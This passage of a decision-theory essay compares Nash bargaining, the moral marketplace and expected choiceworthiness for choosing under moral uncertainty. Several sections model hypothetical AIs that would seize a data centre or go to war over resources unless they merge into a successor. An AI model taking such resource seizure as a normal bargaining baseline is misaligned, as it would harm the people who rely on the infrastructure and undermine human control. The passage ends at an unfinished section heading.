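Even with a fixed list, giving the AIs an equal say ignores what each could get without a deal. Suppose that if they don't merge, the first AI has a 90 per cent chance of seizing the data centre and running plan A, and the second has a 10 per cent chance of seizing it and running plan C. Their expected utilities are then 9 and 1. Plan B gives the first AI only 8, so it would refuse to merge on equal terms.

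Giving each AI a say in proportion to its power doesn't solve this. If they multiply the normalised functions by 0.9 and 0.1, the successor chooses plan A, which gives the second AI 0, and the second AI refuses. Both would accept a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of plan A and a 30 per cent chance of plan B, which gives the first an expected utility of 9.4 and the second 2.1. A successor maximising a weighted sum could choose that lottery only if the weights were exactly 3.5 to 1, and then the lottery would tie with both A and B. To find a deal that both would sign, the AIs have to start from what each could get alone, and they can't work that out from the variance of their utilities.

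## What would rival moral theories agree on?

Any deal between the two AIs has to start from what each could get alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the same theory of bargaining to one person's moral theories, where it is much harder to say what "alone" means. The players in their model are the theories the person takes seriously, and her credence in a theory is its bargaining power. For the donor, the Nash solution is the option x that maximises

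(u₁(x) − d₁)^0.6 × (u₂(x) − d₂)^0.4

Here u₁ and u₂ are x's scores on the human-only and all-animals theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement point's scores on the same theories. The options include the charities and gambles between them. Nobody votes, so the model doesn't depend on misleading delegates about how votes count.

It also avoids the problem of counting theories. Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents, so ten copies of utilitarianism with 9 per cent credence each have the same effect as one copy with 90 per cent. If the ten versions differ slightly, their scores are still nearly equal and the solution hardly changes. Egoists could win Newberry and Ord's vote with 10 delegates out of 100, but they would not win here.

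Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know how to extend the model to theories that don't fit expected utility, such as those with absolute prohibitions, but MEC has the same limitation.

### What happens without a deal?

If merger talks between two companies collapse, the companies go on trading separately, and that outcome is their disagreement point. The donor's moral theories have no equivalent, because they can't act separately and she will do something with the £1,000 in any case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that "bargaining" is only a metaphor here, and they look for whichever disagreement point makes the model's verdicts acceptable.

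The choice of disagreement point matters because an option can't be the solution if it is worse than that point on even one theory, and because a party with little to lose if the talks fail gets better terms.

The disagreement point, the outcome if the theories fail to reach a bargain, could be defined in several ways. One is an imaginary outcome that gives every theory its worst available score at once. Another is the "random dictator", a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory. Bostrom's delegates believe this lottery will decide the outcome, and Greaves uses it as the disagreement point in her talk on the parliamentary model. Other candidates are doing nothing and doing whatever is best apart from morality.

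For the donor, doing nothing means keeping the money. This scores 0 on the human-only theory, the same as the hen campaign (C). On the all-animals theory, it scores about −3.3 if the campaign does four times as much good as malaria nets (A). The table shows the range of confidence she can have in the human-only theory while the solution is still simply to fund the veterinary service (B).

| Disagreement point | Credences in the human-only theory for which she funds B |
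|---|---|
| Worst score on each theory | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Random dictator | 0.45 to 0.63 |
| Keeping the money | 0.23 to 0.73 |

At her actual credence of 0.6, she funds the veterinary service whichever disagreement point she uses. If her credence were 0.7, using the random dictator as the disagreement point would lead to a gamble with a one in four chance of funding malaria nets and a three in four chance of funding the veterinary service. Credence counts twice under the random dictator, once in the lottery and again in the exponents, which is partly why the more credible theory does so well.

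Even "the worst score" is ambiguous, because it depends on which options are counted. In the earlier example, Abdullah is equally confident in an all-species and a humans-only version of utilitarianism, and one of his four grant applications is for experiments on rats. If the disagreement point takes the worst scores among all four applications, it is −50 on the all-species theory and 0 on the humans-only theory. Because his credences are equal, Abdullah can compare applications by multiplying their gains over these scores. Cash transfers get 60 × 10 = 600 and disease eradication gets 65 × 9 = 585, so cash transfers win. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Cash transfers then get 0 × 10 = 0 and disease eradication gets 5 × 9 = 45, so disease eradication wins. Variance normalisation produced the same switch.

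Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to use only the worst scores on the Pareto frontier. But this fix fails as easily here as it did for variance. If Abdullah has 1 per cent credence in the theory on which only migraine research matters, the solution is a 99 per cent chance of cash transfers and a 1 per cent chance of the rat experiments.

### Two options and three

When there are only two options and the theories disagree about them, the bargain turns into a lottery. Give each theory's favourite a score of 1 and the other option 0, and let the disagreement point be the worst scores, 0 and 0. If p is the credence in the first theory and q is the probability of its favourite, the Nash product is

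q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p)

If p is the credence in one of two theories and q is the chance that its favourite option gets, the product q^p(1 − q)^(1 − p) is highest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p. Each theory's favourite therefore gets a chance equal to the credence in that theory, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. Bargaining from a random dictator leads to the same lottery, because with two opposed options no other lottery is better for both sides.

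The couple on the island, with credence 0.4 in the total view and 0.6 in the average view, should therefore have a child with probability 0.4. The answer would be the same if the child added 500 units to total happiness instead of 5. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, they should not have the child, because any chance of a child is worse than doing nothing on the average view. They should not have the child even if their credence in the average view is only 0.01.

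Adding a third option can replace the lottery with a compromise. Suppose the scores are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with the worst scores again as the disagreement point. A gamble between the first option and the compromise that scores x on the first theory scores 7/3 × (1 − x) on the second. The Nash product is then proportional to x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p), which is highest at x = p. But x is at least 0.7 for these gambles, so when p is below 0.7 the best of them is the compromise itself. By symmetry, the compromise is the best choice overall whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. At p = 0.8, the solution is a one in three chance of the first option and a two in three chance of the compromise.

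The result seems to show the readiness to compromise that Newberry and Ord wanted. But if we take the scores at face value, MEC also selects the compromise here for credences between 0.3 and 0.7, because 0.7 is greater than both p and 1 − p in that range. The two rules differ only outside it, where MEC switches at once to the more credible theory's favourite and the bargain moves towards it gradually.

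### An aversion to moral risk

Whatever maximises a product also maximises its logarithm, so the bargain maximises

Σ pᵢ × ln(uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)

This looks like MEC, with credence-weighted logarithms of gains in place of scores. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows. Raising a theory's gain from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to its logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.11. The bargain therefore favors moderate gains on every theory over a large gain on one and a small gain on another.

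Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this kind of caution with a small example. A person is evenly divided between two theories and must choose between two acts, whose scores may depend on a fair coin flip.

| Act | Heads: first theory, second theory | Tails: first theory, second theory |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| b | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

If the scores are taken at face value, each act has an even chance of scoring 2 or 1 on the true theory, so MEC ranks the acts equally. With a disagreement point of 0 on both theories, the bargain ranks act a higher, because its expected score of 1.5 on each theory gives it a Nash product of 1.5, against √2 ≈ 1.41 for act b. But choosing act a makes a person no safer overall, because it replaces the risk about which theory is true with an equal risk about how a coin will land.

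The same feature can support dividing a donation. In another of their cases, James has a fixed budget for two charities, one that fights poverty and one that helps animals. One of his theories strongly favours the first, and the other strongly favours the second. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that many people in his position feel drawn to splitting the budget.

Suppose James has £1,000, his credence in the theory favouring the poverty charity is 0.6, and each extra pound does as much good as the one before. Under MEC, he should give everything to one charity, unless the two have exactly equal expected choiceworthiness. If the disagreement point is set at the worst scores, the bargain is to give £600 to the poverty charity and £400 to the animal charity, because the two-option result also applies to shares of a budget.

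However, James could satisfy the bargain equally well by tossing a weighted coin, with a 60 per cent chance that all £1,000 goes to the poverty charity and a 40 per cent chance that it all goes to the animal charity. On each theory, the coin toss has the same expected value as the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. They also point out that the bargain can rank an act that might turn out extremely well or extremely badly on every theory as highly as one that is safe on all of them.

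A defender of the coin toss could say that if many donors each tossed a coin, their combined money would end up divided anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors. They would rather settle the right answer for one person first, then ask what happens when everyone follows it.

Their objection removes a reason for preferring the bargain to MEC. If James cares whether he splits the money or tosses the coin, then either his theories don't value every pound equally, in which case MEC can recommend a split too, or his preference comes from somewhere other than those theories. But the objection is less effective against the bargain itself. Someone whose theories value every pound equally has no moral reason, on either theory, to mind the coin toss. The bargain also violates independence because it ranks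 a mixture above both extremes, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count that as an objection on its own.

### When a theory with little credence still decides

The bargain seems to resist fanaticism well. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. Under MEC, a small credence in insect suffering could lead her to devote nearly all her time and money to relieving it. Under the bargain, the number of insects alone can't have this effect, because multiplying one theory's scores by a trillion doesn't change the solution.

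Her bargain could still go badly wrong if the disagreement point is unfavourable to the more credible theory. Let p₁ be her credence in the ordinary view and a₁ the act it favours, and let p₂ be her small credence in the view that insects suffer and a₂ the act that view favours. If these are the only two options, apart from gambles between them, and both improve on the disagreement point d on both views, the bargain selects a₂ outright when

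p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

Suppose p₂ is 0.01 and that, on the view that insects suffer, disagreement would be about as bad as a₁. The last fraction is then close to 1. Heiyau devotes herself entirely to insects if, on the ordinary view, the drop from a₂ to the disagreement point is more than 99 times the drop from a₁ to a₂. This would make sense in a real negotiation, where a party desperate to avoid a breakdown accepts poor terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that this explanation won't comfort anyone who finds the result fanatical, and it is hard to see why an imaginary breakdown should determine how Heiyau spends her life.

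Doing nothing is the most dangerous disagreement point in this respect, because it gives a veto to any theory that ranks inaction first, however little credence that theory has. The average view had such a veto in the couple's case. The random dictator is much safer. If a theory has 99 per cent credence, the solution must be at least as good by that theory's standards as a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of the option it ranks first.

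Philosophers still disagree about whether a rule should avoid fanaticism at all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any rule which avoids it is objectionably timid. At some point, such a rule will reject an enormously larger prize because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) looks for rules that avoid fanaticism without bargaining. Its example is a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains a person who has collapsed. There is a 50 per cent chance that the left-hand room's four residents are still inside. Under utilitarianism, choosing the left room scores −1 and choosing the right room scores −2. Under a duty-based theory, choosing the left room scores −10,000, because the robot would be abandoning someone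 it knows to be in danger, and choosing the right room scores −1,000.

With credences of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the duty-based theory, the left room scores −100.99 under MEC and the right room scores −11.98. The robot therefore goes right, although it is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism, under which it should go left. It would also go right if it chose the option whose worst score on any theory is highest.

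Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would then settle the whole ranking. A theory with 1 per cent credence that merely breaks a tie doesn't make a rule fanatical. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small. They then test two alternatives:

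- The trimmed mean ignores the theories that give an option its highest and lowest scores, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. It isn't fanatical at level k or below, but it is at any higher level.
- The highest median ranks each option by its middle score, after weighting the theories by credence. It isn't fanatical at any level below 0.5.

Both alternatives send the robot left if k is at least 0.01. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the highest median has a serious drawback, because any theory with more than half the credence decides every choice, however much is at stake under the others. Suppose that Susan, the doctor with one vial of the drug, is 51 per cent sure that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing. The median score is then 49 for splitting the vial and 50 for saving Anne, so under this rule she should save Anne and let Charlotte die, which is the choice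 that seemed reckless.

Under the trimmed mean, Susan would split the drug if k is 0.1, and Szabo and colleagues lean towards this sort of compromise. But trimming again makes the result depend on how theories are counted. At that setting, a single extreme theory with 12 per cent credence is too large to trim and keeps all its influence. If it is divided into two identical copies with 6 per cent each, the rule drops one of them. Both alternatives also assume that the theories already share a scale, which the bargain does not. With the worst scores as the disagreement point, the bargain gives the robot a 99 per cent chance of going left.

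### Theories that own a share of the money

Another way to set the disagreement point is to give each theory some property. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts with a banker who plans to give away most of what she earns. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of her money. If each theory owns a share of her donations equal to her credence in it, the global health theory controls 60 per cent of them. Theories can also trade with each other when both would benefit. Plant took up a similar idea in 2022, and he, Lloyd and Patrick Kaczmarek later developed it into what they call the moral marketplace.

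In their example of a 60/40 donor, Jane is choosing between deworming pills and soup kitchens. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a pound spent on deworming is worth 5 and a pound spent on soup kitchens is worth 1. On her other theory, the values are reversed. Under MEC, a pound is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 if spent on deworming and 2.6 if spent on soup kitchens, so Jane gives everything to deworming. If her credence in the first theory fell from 0.51 to 0.49, MEC would move her entire fortune to soup kitchens.

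In the marketplace, 60 per cent of her money goes to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens, because neither theory's representative can offer the other a better deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model gives the same split if the disagreement point is the worst scores. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, deworming gets 65 per cent.

A trade benefits both theories when they would otherwise work against each other. Let f, c and m be the shares of Jane's money that go to the fertility programme, the contraception programme and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the result as follows.

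Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

The original example divides the donor's credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Suppose instead that she has £1,000 and a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism and 0.4 in anti-natalism. Without a deal, £600 goes to fertility and £400 to contraception, which scores 2 on total utilitarianism and −2 on anti-natalism. But £400 of the fertility money only cancels out the contraception money. If each side moves £400 to malaria nets, the scores rise to 4.4 and 0.4, a gain of 2.4 for both.

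The Nash solution goes further, giving about £879 to the nets and £121 to fertility, because moving money from fertility to nets helps on anti-natalism nearly twice as much as it hurts on total utilitarianism. The gains over the disagreement point are about 1.8 on total utilitarianism and 3.4 on anti-natalism. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the theories equal bargaining power in Nash's rule, so credences affect the result only through the shares. If credences also set bargaining power, fertility would get £174. They consider the difference unimportant for their purposes, but anyone applying the rule to real money would have to decide whether credences should set bargaining power as well as the shares.

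They also claim the marketplace is less demanding than MEC. George could spend his savings on his dream car or give them to a malaria charity. On his commonsense theory either choice is fine, but he also has some credence in Peter Singer's view that keeping the money is seriously wrong. Giving is never worse and might be much better, so MEC seems to require him to give everything. In the marketplace, Singer's representative has nothing to offer the commonsense one. George may therefore give only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view, and spend the rest on the car.

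This result conflicts with a condition Kaczmarek and colleagues accept, that the outcome of a bargain must lie on the Pareto frontier. Giving everything is better on Singer's view and no worse on the commonsense theory, so by that standard George shouldn't keep any of the money. The Nash product can't rank his choices, because the commonsense gain is zero whatever he does, which makes every product zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that both choices are acceptable.

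When a choice can't be divided, each theory gets a different kind of property, a lottery ticket. Suppose 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves some of each. On Singer's view, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on Shelly Kagan's, it counts a quarter as much.

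| Choice | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

With equal credences, a lottery between each view's favourite option is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery on both views, so the representatives agree to it. If a giraffe's life has the same value on both views, the best option under MEC is instead to save the canaries, which has an expected value of 12.5, compared with 12 for blocking neither shaft.

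Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The lottery then gives the man a 10 per cent chance of being pushed to his death. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to let the representatives bargain as though the lottery were real, then do whatever it would have made most likely. This spares the man, but it uses Bostrom's trick again, and in a choice like this it amounts to following one's favourite theory.

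A more basic objection to all these proposals is that they assume the shares instead of deriving them. A person's credence in a theory should presumably affect what she does, but it doesn't follow that 40 per cent credence entitles the theory to 40 per cent of her money. The proposals justify dividing her donations this way only by assuming that each theory already owns its share.

Kaczmarek and colleagues can reply that every bargain needs a disagreement point, and that theirs has a rationale because markets begin with property rights, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose a disagreement point for its simplicity and the verdicts it yields. Kaczmarek and colleagues also appeal to the intuition that influence should match credence. The reply shows that their starting point is no more arbitrary than the alternatives, but not that the shares are right. People in a market own what they have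 earned, bought or been given, and a moral theory hasn't earned, bought or been given its share. The case for the shares therefore rests on the intuition, so the marketplace can't also be credited with explaining it.

### A softer verdict

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. They compared bargaining with MEC using a structural method such as variance normalisation. They thought resistance to fanaticism might favour bargaining, but preferred MEC because bargaining is averse to moral risk and can give different results depending on whether a person settles several choices together or one at a time.

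In the abstract of the 2024 version, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it an open question which approach is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the new conclusion that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC but "neither is it clearly inferior". The earlier verdict is still in circulation because the working paper's web page carries the old abstract alongside a note that the journal has published the paper.

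The published text repeats the complaint about separate and combined choices almost word for word, and it still includes the worry that bargaining will sometimes require people to act at random. But its verdict on bargaining compared with MEC is softer. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite an unpublished argument by Lloyd that could justify this change. Lloyd argues that MEC with normalised scores also gives different answers when a person combines her choices. If he is right, the 2019 draft's case for MEC depends mainly on moral risk, and so on whether a donor who wants to split her money should be equally happy to let a coin toss decide where all of it goes. Plant had already tentatively favoured bargaining in 2022.

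## Does bargaining produce an expected-utility maximiser?

Under the Nash rule, the donor can rank a coin toss between two options above both of them. An expected-utility maximiser never does this, because it values a gamble at the average of its utilities for the possible results, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

If the only deal two AIs could agree on were a gamble that they jointly ranked above both of its outcomes, it seems they could not agree to build an expected-utility maximiser.

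### When a coin toss beats both options

Suppose the donor has equal credence in her two theories and can fund only malaria nets (A) or the hen campaign (C). The Nash products below use the scores of 10 and 0 from her original table and a disagreement point of −2 on both theories.

| Option | Gain, human-only theory | Gain, all-animals theory | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (A) | 12 | 2 | √(12 × 2) ≈ 4.9 |
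| Hen campaign (C) | 2 | 12 | √(2 × 12) ≈ 4.9 |
| Fair coin toss between A and C | 7 | 7 | √(7 × 7) = 7 |

This ranking violates independence. A and C rank equally, so independence requires them to still rank equally after the donor mixes each of them half and half with A. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing C with A gives the coin toss, but A has a Nash product of 4.9 and the coin toss has one of 7.

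Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this argument in general form. The Nash rule selects from a set of options but doesn't rank them, so they treat one option as at least as good as another if the rule permits choosing it from the pair. They add that every version of MEC satisfies independence. Therefore, no exchange rate between theories will turn the Nash rule into MEC.

Like every Nash outcome, the coin toss maximises a weighted sum of utilities. But the weights here are equal, so A and C give the same sum, and the weights alone give the donor no reason to prefer the coin toss to either of them.

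### Paperclips and staples

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) found the same difficulty among agents, soon after suggesting that AIs could merge by adding up their utility functions. One of his two AIs wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe they can reach becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe equally.

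Suppose that in a war each AI would have a 30 per cent chance of reaching its goal, with a 40 per cent chance that neither would. A successor with both AIs' resources would do much better, though staples are slightly harder to make.

| What happens | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Successor makes paperclips | 0.95 | 0 |
| Successor makes staples | 0 | 0.90 |
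| Successor makes half of each | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss between paperclips and staples | 0.475 | 0.45 |

A successor that maximised the sum of the two utilities would make paperclips, because 0.95 is more than 0.90. The staple AI can work out in advance that it would get nothing from the merger and 0.30 from a war, so it refuses to merge.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If the staple AI's weight is more than 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06 times the paperclip AI's, the successor makes staples and the paperclip AI refuses. At exactly that ratio, the successor is indifferent between paperclips, staples and every lottery between them. It might toss a coin, but it might also make only paperclips or only staples, so neither parent would agree to the deal.

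Yet both AIs prefer the coin toss to war. With equal power, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 49 per cent chance of paperclips and a 51 per cent chance of staples, which gives the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.467 and the staple AI 0.458. Dai thought that each AI would hold out for a chance of success close to 50 per cent. That would be right if the AIs were equally strong and lost little by fighting. War is more wasteful in this example, so each would accept any lottery that gave its own goal more than about a one in three chance.

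Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to obey standard decision theory. He suggested that economists and philosophers developed the theory for individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent a group's interests. He found a similar problem when the parents have different beliefs.

How often the problem arises depends on what the AIs want. If each parent's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, as it was when the two AIs divided computing time, a successor that weighted them equally would split the universe evenly without a lottery. The problem arises when no available compromise is better for both sides than a lottery. This can happen when goals have a threshold, like Dai's, or when there are few plans to choose from. For example, when the theorem-proving AI had a 90 per cent chance of seizing the data centre, both AIs preferred a lottery between plans A and B to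 fighting, but neither plan alone would have satisfied them both.

### Tossing the coin first

One reply to Dai is that the parent AIs can toss the coin before they build anything. Both hand over their power, they toss a coin that they both trust, and a new AI then maximises the winner's utility function. The new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. It has no use for a coin, because its utility function values only paperclips or only staples.

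The parents have to give up the ability to fight before they see how the coin lands. Otherwise, if it lands on paperclips, the staple AI can expect nothing from the merger and would do better to go to war for its 30 per cent chance.

If they can do that, the reply seems right, because no agent involved has to violate independence. The staple AI prefers the toss to war but would much rather have staples for certain, and the paperclip AI also prefers the toss to war but would much rather have paperclips for certain. The ranking of the toss above both results is part of their agreement, and no single agent needs to have that preference.

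A commenter in a forum discussion of mergers generalised the idea into a recipe with three steps:

1. Build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of the parents' utilities. This reaches every corner of the Pareto frontier.
2. Add a rule for breaking ties, such as maximising the sum of both utilities and then, among the options that tie, maximising the first parent's utility. This reaches some points at the ends of the frontier's flat stretches.
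3. Choose at random which of these successors to build. This reaches everything else on the flat stretches.

In the data centre, the corners are plans A, B and C. The lottery that both AIs would accept gives A a 70 per cent chance and B a 30 per cent chance, so it lies on the straight line between them. To carry it out, the AIs could arrange a 70 per cent chance of building a successor with weights of 4 to 1, which would choose A, and a 30 per cent chance of building one with equal weights, which would choose B.

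Another commenter objected that the tie-breaking step is unnecessary, since any point on a straight stretch is a mixture of the corners at its ends. The recipe's proposer replied that a straight stretch can bend gradually into a curve. The point where the bend begins isn't a corner, and any weights that make it optimal make the whole straight stretch optimal too. He agreed that this probably doesn't matter when the number of options is finite.

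A successor with a tie-breaking rule isn't strictly an expected-utility maximiser, so it is better if the AIs can skip the second step. Such a successor satisfies independence but not continuity, because it would never accept even the smallest loss on the main sum for any gain on the tie-breaker. With a finite list of plans, the AIs can avoid this problem by giving one parent a tiny amount of extra weight.

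### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The idea that a lottery can be better than either of its results is older in economics than Dai's example. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used it against Harsanyi's claim that society should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, explains the objection with two people who have equal claims to an indivisible good. Society is indifferent about which of them gets it, but tossing a fair coin seems better than handing it to one of them, because the coin gives each an equal chance. A weighted sum of expected utilities cannot rank the coin toss higher.

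Diamond's reason for the coin toss is different from Dai's. In Dai's example, the staple AI has to be offered a chance because it would otherwise go to war. In Diamond's, the lottery is better even if the loser can do nothing about losing.

Karni thinks Harsanyi's mistake was to treat a fair procedure as just another risk. He borrows an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She doesn't mind which child goes. She could toss a coin in another room and announce the result, or toss it in front of them. Each child's chances are the same either way, but she may well prefer the second method, because the children would see that it was fair.

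He therefore counts the procedure as part of the outcome. Suppose each child's utility is the square root of the chance that the procedure gives them. A fair toss in front of them then gives each child √0.5 ≈ 0.71, or 1.41 in total, whereas handing the ticket to either child gives a total of 1. So if the mother maximises the sum of the children's utilities, she prefers the toss. She doesn't violate independence, because "Abigail goes after a fair toss" and "Abigail goes because her mother chose her" are now different outcomes.

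This works for the children because they care how their mother decides, but the paperclip and staple AIs value a universe of paperclips the same whether it came from a coin toss or a decree. If their successor valued the toss for its own sake, it would distinguish between outcomes that both original AIs rank equally. That would violate the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem, so the AIs can't use Karni's solution without giving up another assumption of the argument for weighted sums.

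Nor does Diamond's objection give the donor a reason to toss a coin, because a moral theory, unlike Abigail, can't be wronged.

Karni also describes an alternative by Epstein and Segal, who keep Harsanyi's outcomes but replace independence with weaker conditions. Society then ranks gambles by a quadratic function, which can include the product of two people's expected utilities. For two parties with equal power, the Nash product is equivalent to such a function. Ranking gambles by the Nash rule therefore has a precedent in welfare economics, although Epstein and Segal wanted to represent a society's concern for fairness rather than describe a deal, as Nash did.

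### Garrabrant's couple

The decision theory researcher Scott Garrabrant goes further and argues that a rational agent can violate independence to be fair to its parts. In his account, called geometric rationality, the agent ranks gambles by the Nash product of its parts' expected utilities, with each part's weight as its bargaining power and the disagreement point at zero. An expected-utility maximiser is the special case of an agent with only one part.

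Garrabrant's example is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the following fit his description.

| Destination | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 |
| California | 2 | 20 |

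Without the job, the couple would choose Boston, where the product of their utilities is 2 × 5 = 10, over Atlanta, where it is 3 × 1 = 3. With the job in prospect, they compare two plans that both involve moving to California if Bob gets the offer. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2, with a product of 35.6. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 17, with a product of 34. They choose Atlanta because Bob already does so well from the chance of California. This violates independence, because mixing both cities with the same chance of California has reversed the couple's preference between them.

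Some readers thought the couple could do better with a side payment. If the job fell through, they would move to Boston and Bob would compensate Alice. Garrabrant answered that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for compensation to work well. Others said that a couple has no preferences of its own, only a procedure for combining two people's preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. He also thinks individuals can reasonably treat their own competing preferences this way, which would make the example relevant to the donor too.

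### Tossing the coin again

The usual case against such agents is that other people can exploit them. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one meant to show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Suppose the couple start with Boston as their fallback and pay a penny to change it to Atlanta. The job then falls through, they compare the two cities again, and they pay another penny to change back to Boston, which leaves them with their original fallback and two pennies poorer.

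Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay the second penny. They chose Atlanta because of how well Bob would have done in California, and learning that he didn't get the job doesn't change that reason. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that defends the same conclusion, quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant said that arguments for utility functions assume an agent stops caring about the possibilities it has ruled out. The essay also explains Peter Hammond's result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and always chooses by looking only at what can still happen. An agent that gives up the second condition can violate independence and still carry out every plan. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

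A lottery raises the same issue more sharply. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) describes someone who is indifferent between X and Y but prefers a fair coin toss between them. Once the coin has landed, they seem to have a reason to toss it again. If they instead preferred X to Y, they would never accept Y when it came up.

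A successor that applies the Nash rule afresh after each lottery could go on holding lotteries forever without making paperclips or staples. If the result is staples, making them would give the paperclip AI less than war would have, so the rule excludes that option and the successor holds another lottery. The same thing happens if the result is paperclips.

Machina answers, as Dekel and colleagues report, that a person's later preferences should take account of the risks they have already borne. On this view, the successor should now make staples because it has already given paperclips a chance. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina also says that the charge of inconsistency assumes a dynamic version of the principle these agents reject. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) similarly argues that if an agent values some ways of spreading its chances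 in their own right, its behaviour in such cases can't show that it is irrational.

These replies show that a non-maximiser can avoid the endless tosses, but not that it has good reason to prefer the toss. An agent can also stick to plans without violating independence, since it can rank complete plans by expected utility and carry out the best one. Another drawback of resolute choice is that when the job falls through, Alice and Bob must move to Atlanta even if, considering only the two cities, they would rather live in Boston.

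### Which successor would the parents build?

If the paperclip and staple AIs toss a coin first, their successor will have one parent's goal. Under the three-step recipe, the data-centre AIs may instead get a successor with a compromise goal, such as the equally weighted one that leads it to choose plan B. Garrabrant's account would allow a third kind of successor, which isn't an expected-utility maximiser and chooses to give each parent's goal a fair chance.

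The parents gain nothing by building the third kind of successor for a single lottery. If it keeps to the result, it makes staples after a toss that favours staples, just as a staple maximiser would. The parents' expected utilities are also the same either way when they sign the deal. A successor with one goal seems easier to check, because the parents don't have to verify that it will remember the toss and resist holding another.

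Even Garrabrant's couple could delegate their decision to an expected-utility maximiser. With the numbers in the table, a successor that gave Alice's utilities between 4 and 19 times the weight of Bob's would choose California if the job came through and Atlanta otherwise. The weights implied by the couple's plan are in the ratio 16.2 to 2.2, or about 7.4 to 1, which is within that range. If California had never been a possibility, their bargain would have implied a ratio of 2.5 to 1, and the successor would have chosen Boston. Each successor satisfies independence. The reversal between Atlanta and Boston appears only when we compare the two bargains, because the prospect of California changes the weights.

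Bargaining can therefore produce an expected-utility maximiser, at least when the parents share beliefs and can bind themselves before any coin lands. But the donor doesn't hand her money to a successor. If a coin toss selects the hen campaign, she still has the same credences and the same £1,000, and if she applies the Nash rule again, the result will be another coin toss.

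## Which decisions does the bargain cover, and when is it struck?

The donor will face many moral choices besides what to do with her £1,000. Her imagined delegates could bargain over each choice separately or settle them all in a single bargain. Under the Nash rule, the two procedures can lead her to act differently even if her credences and theories stay the same.

### Jenny's two choices

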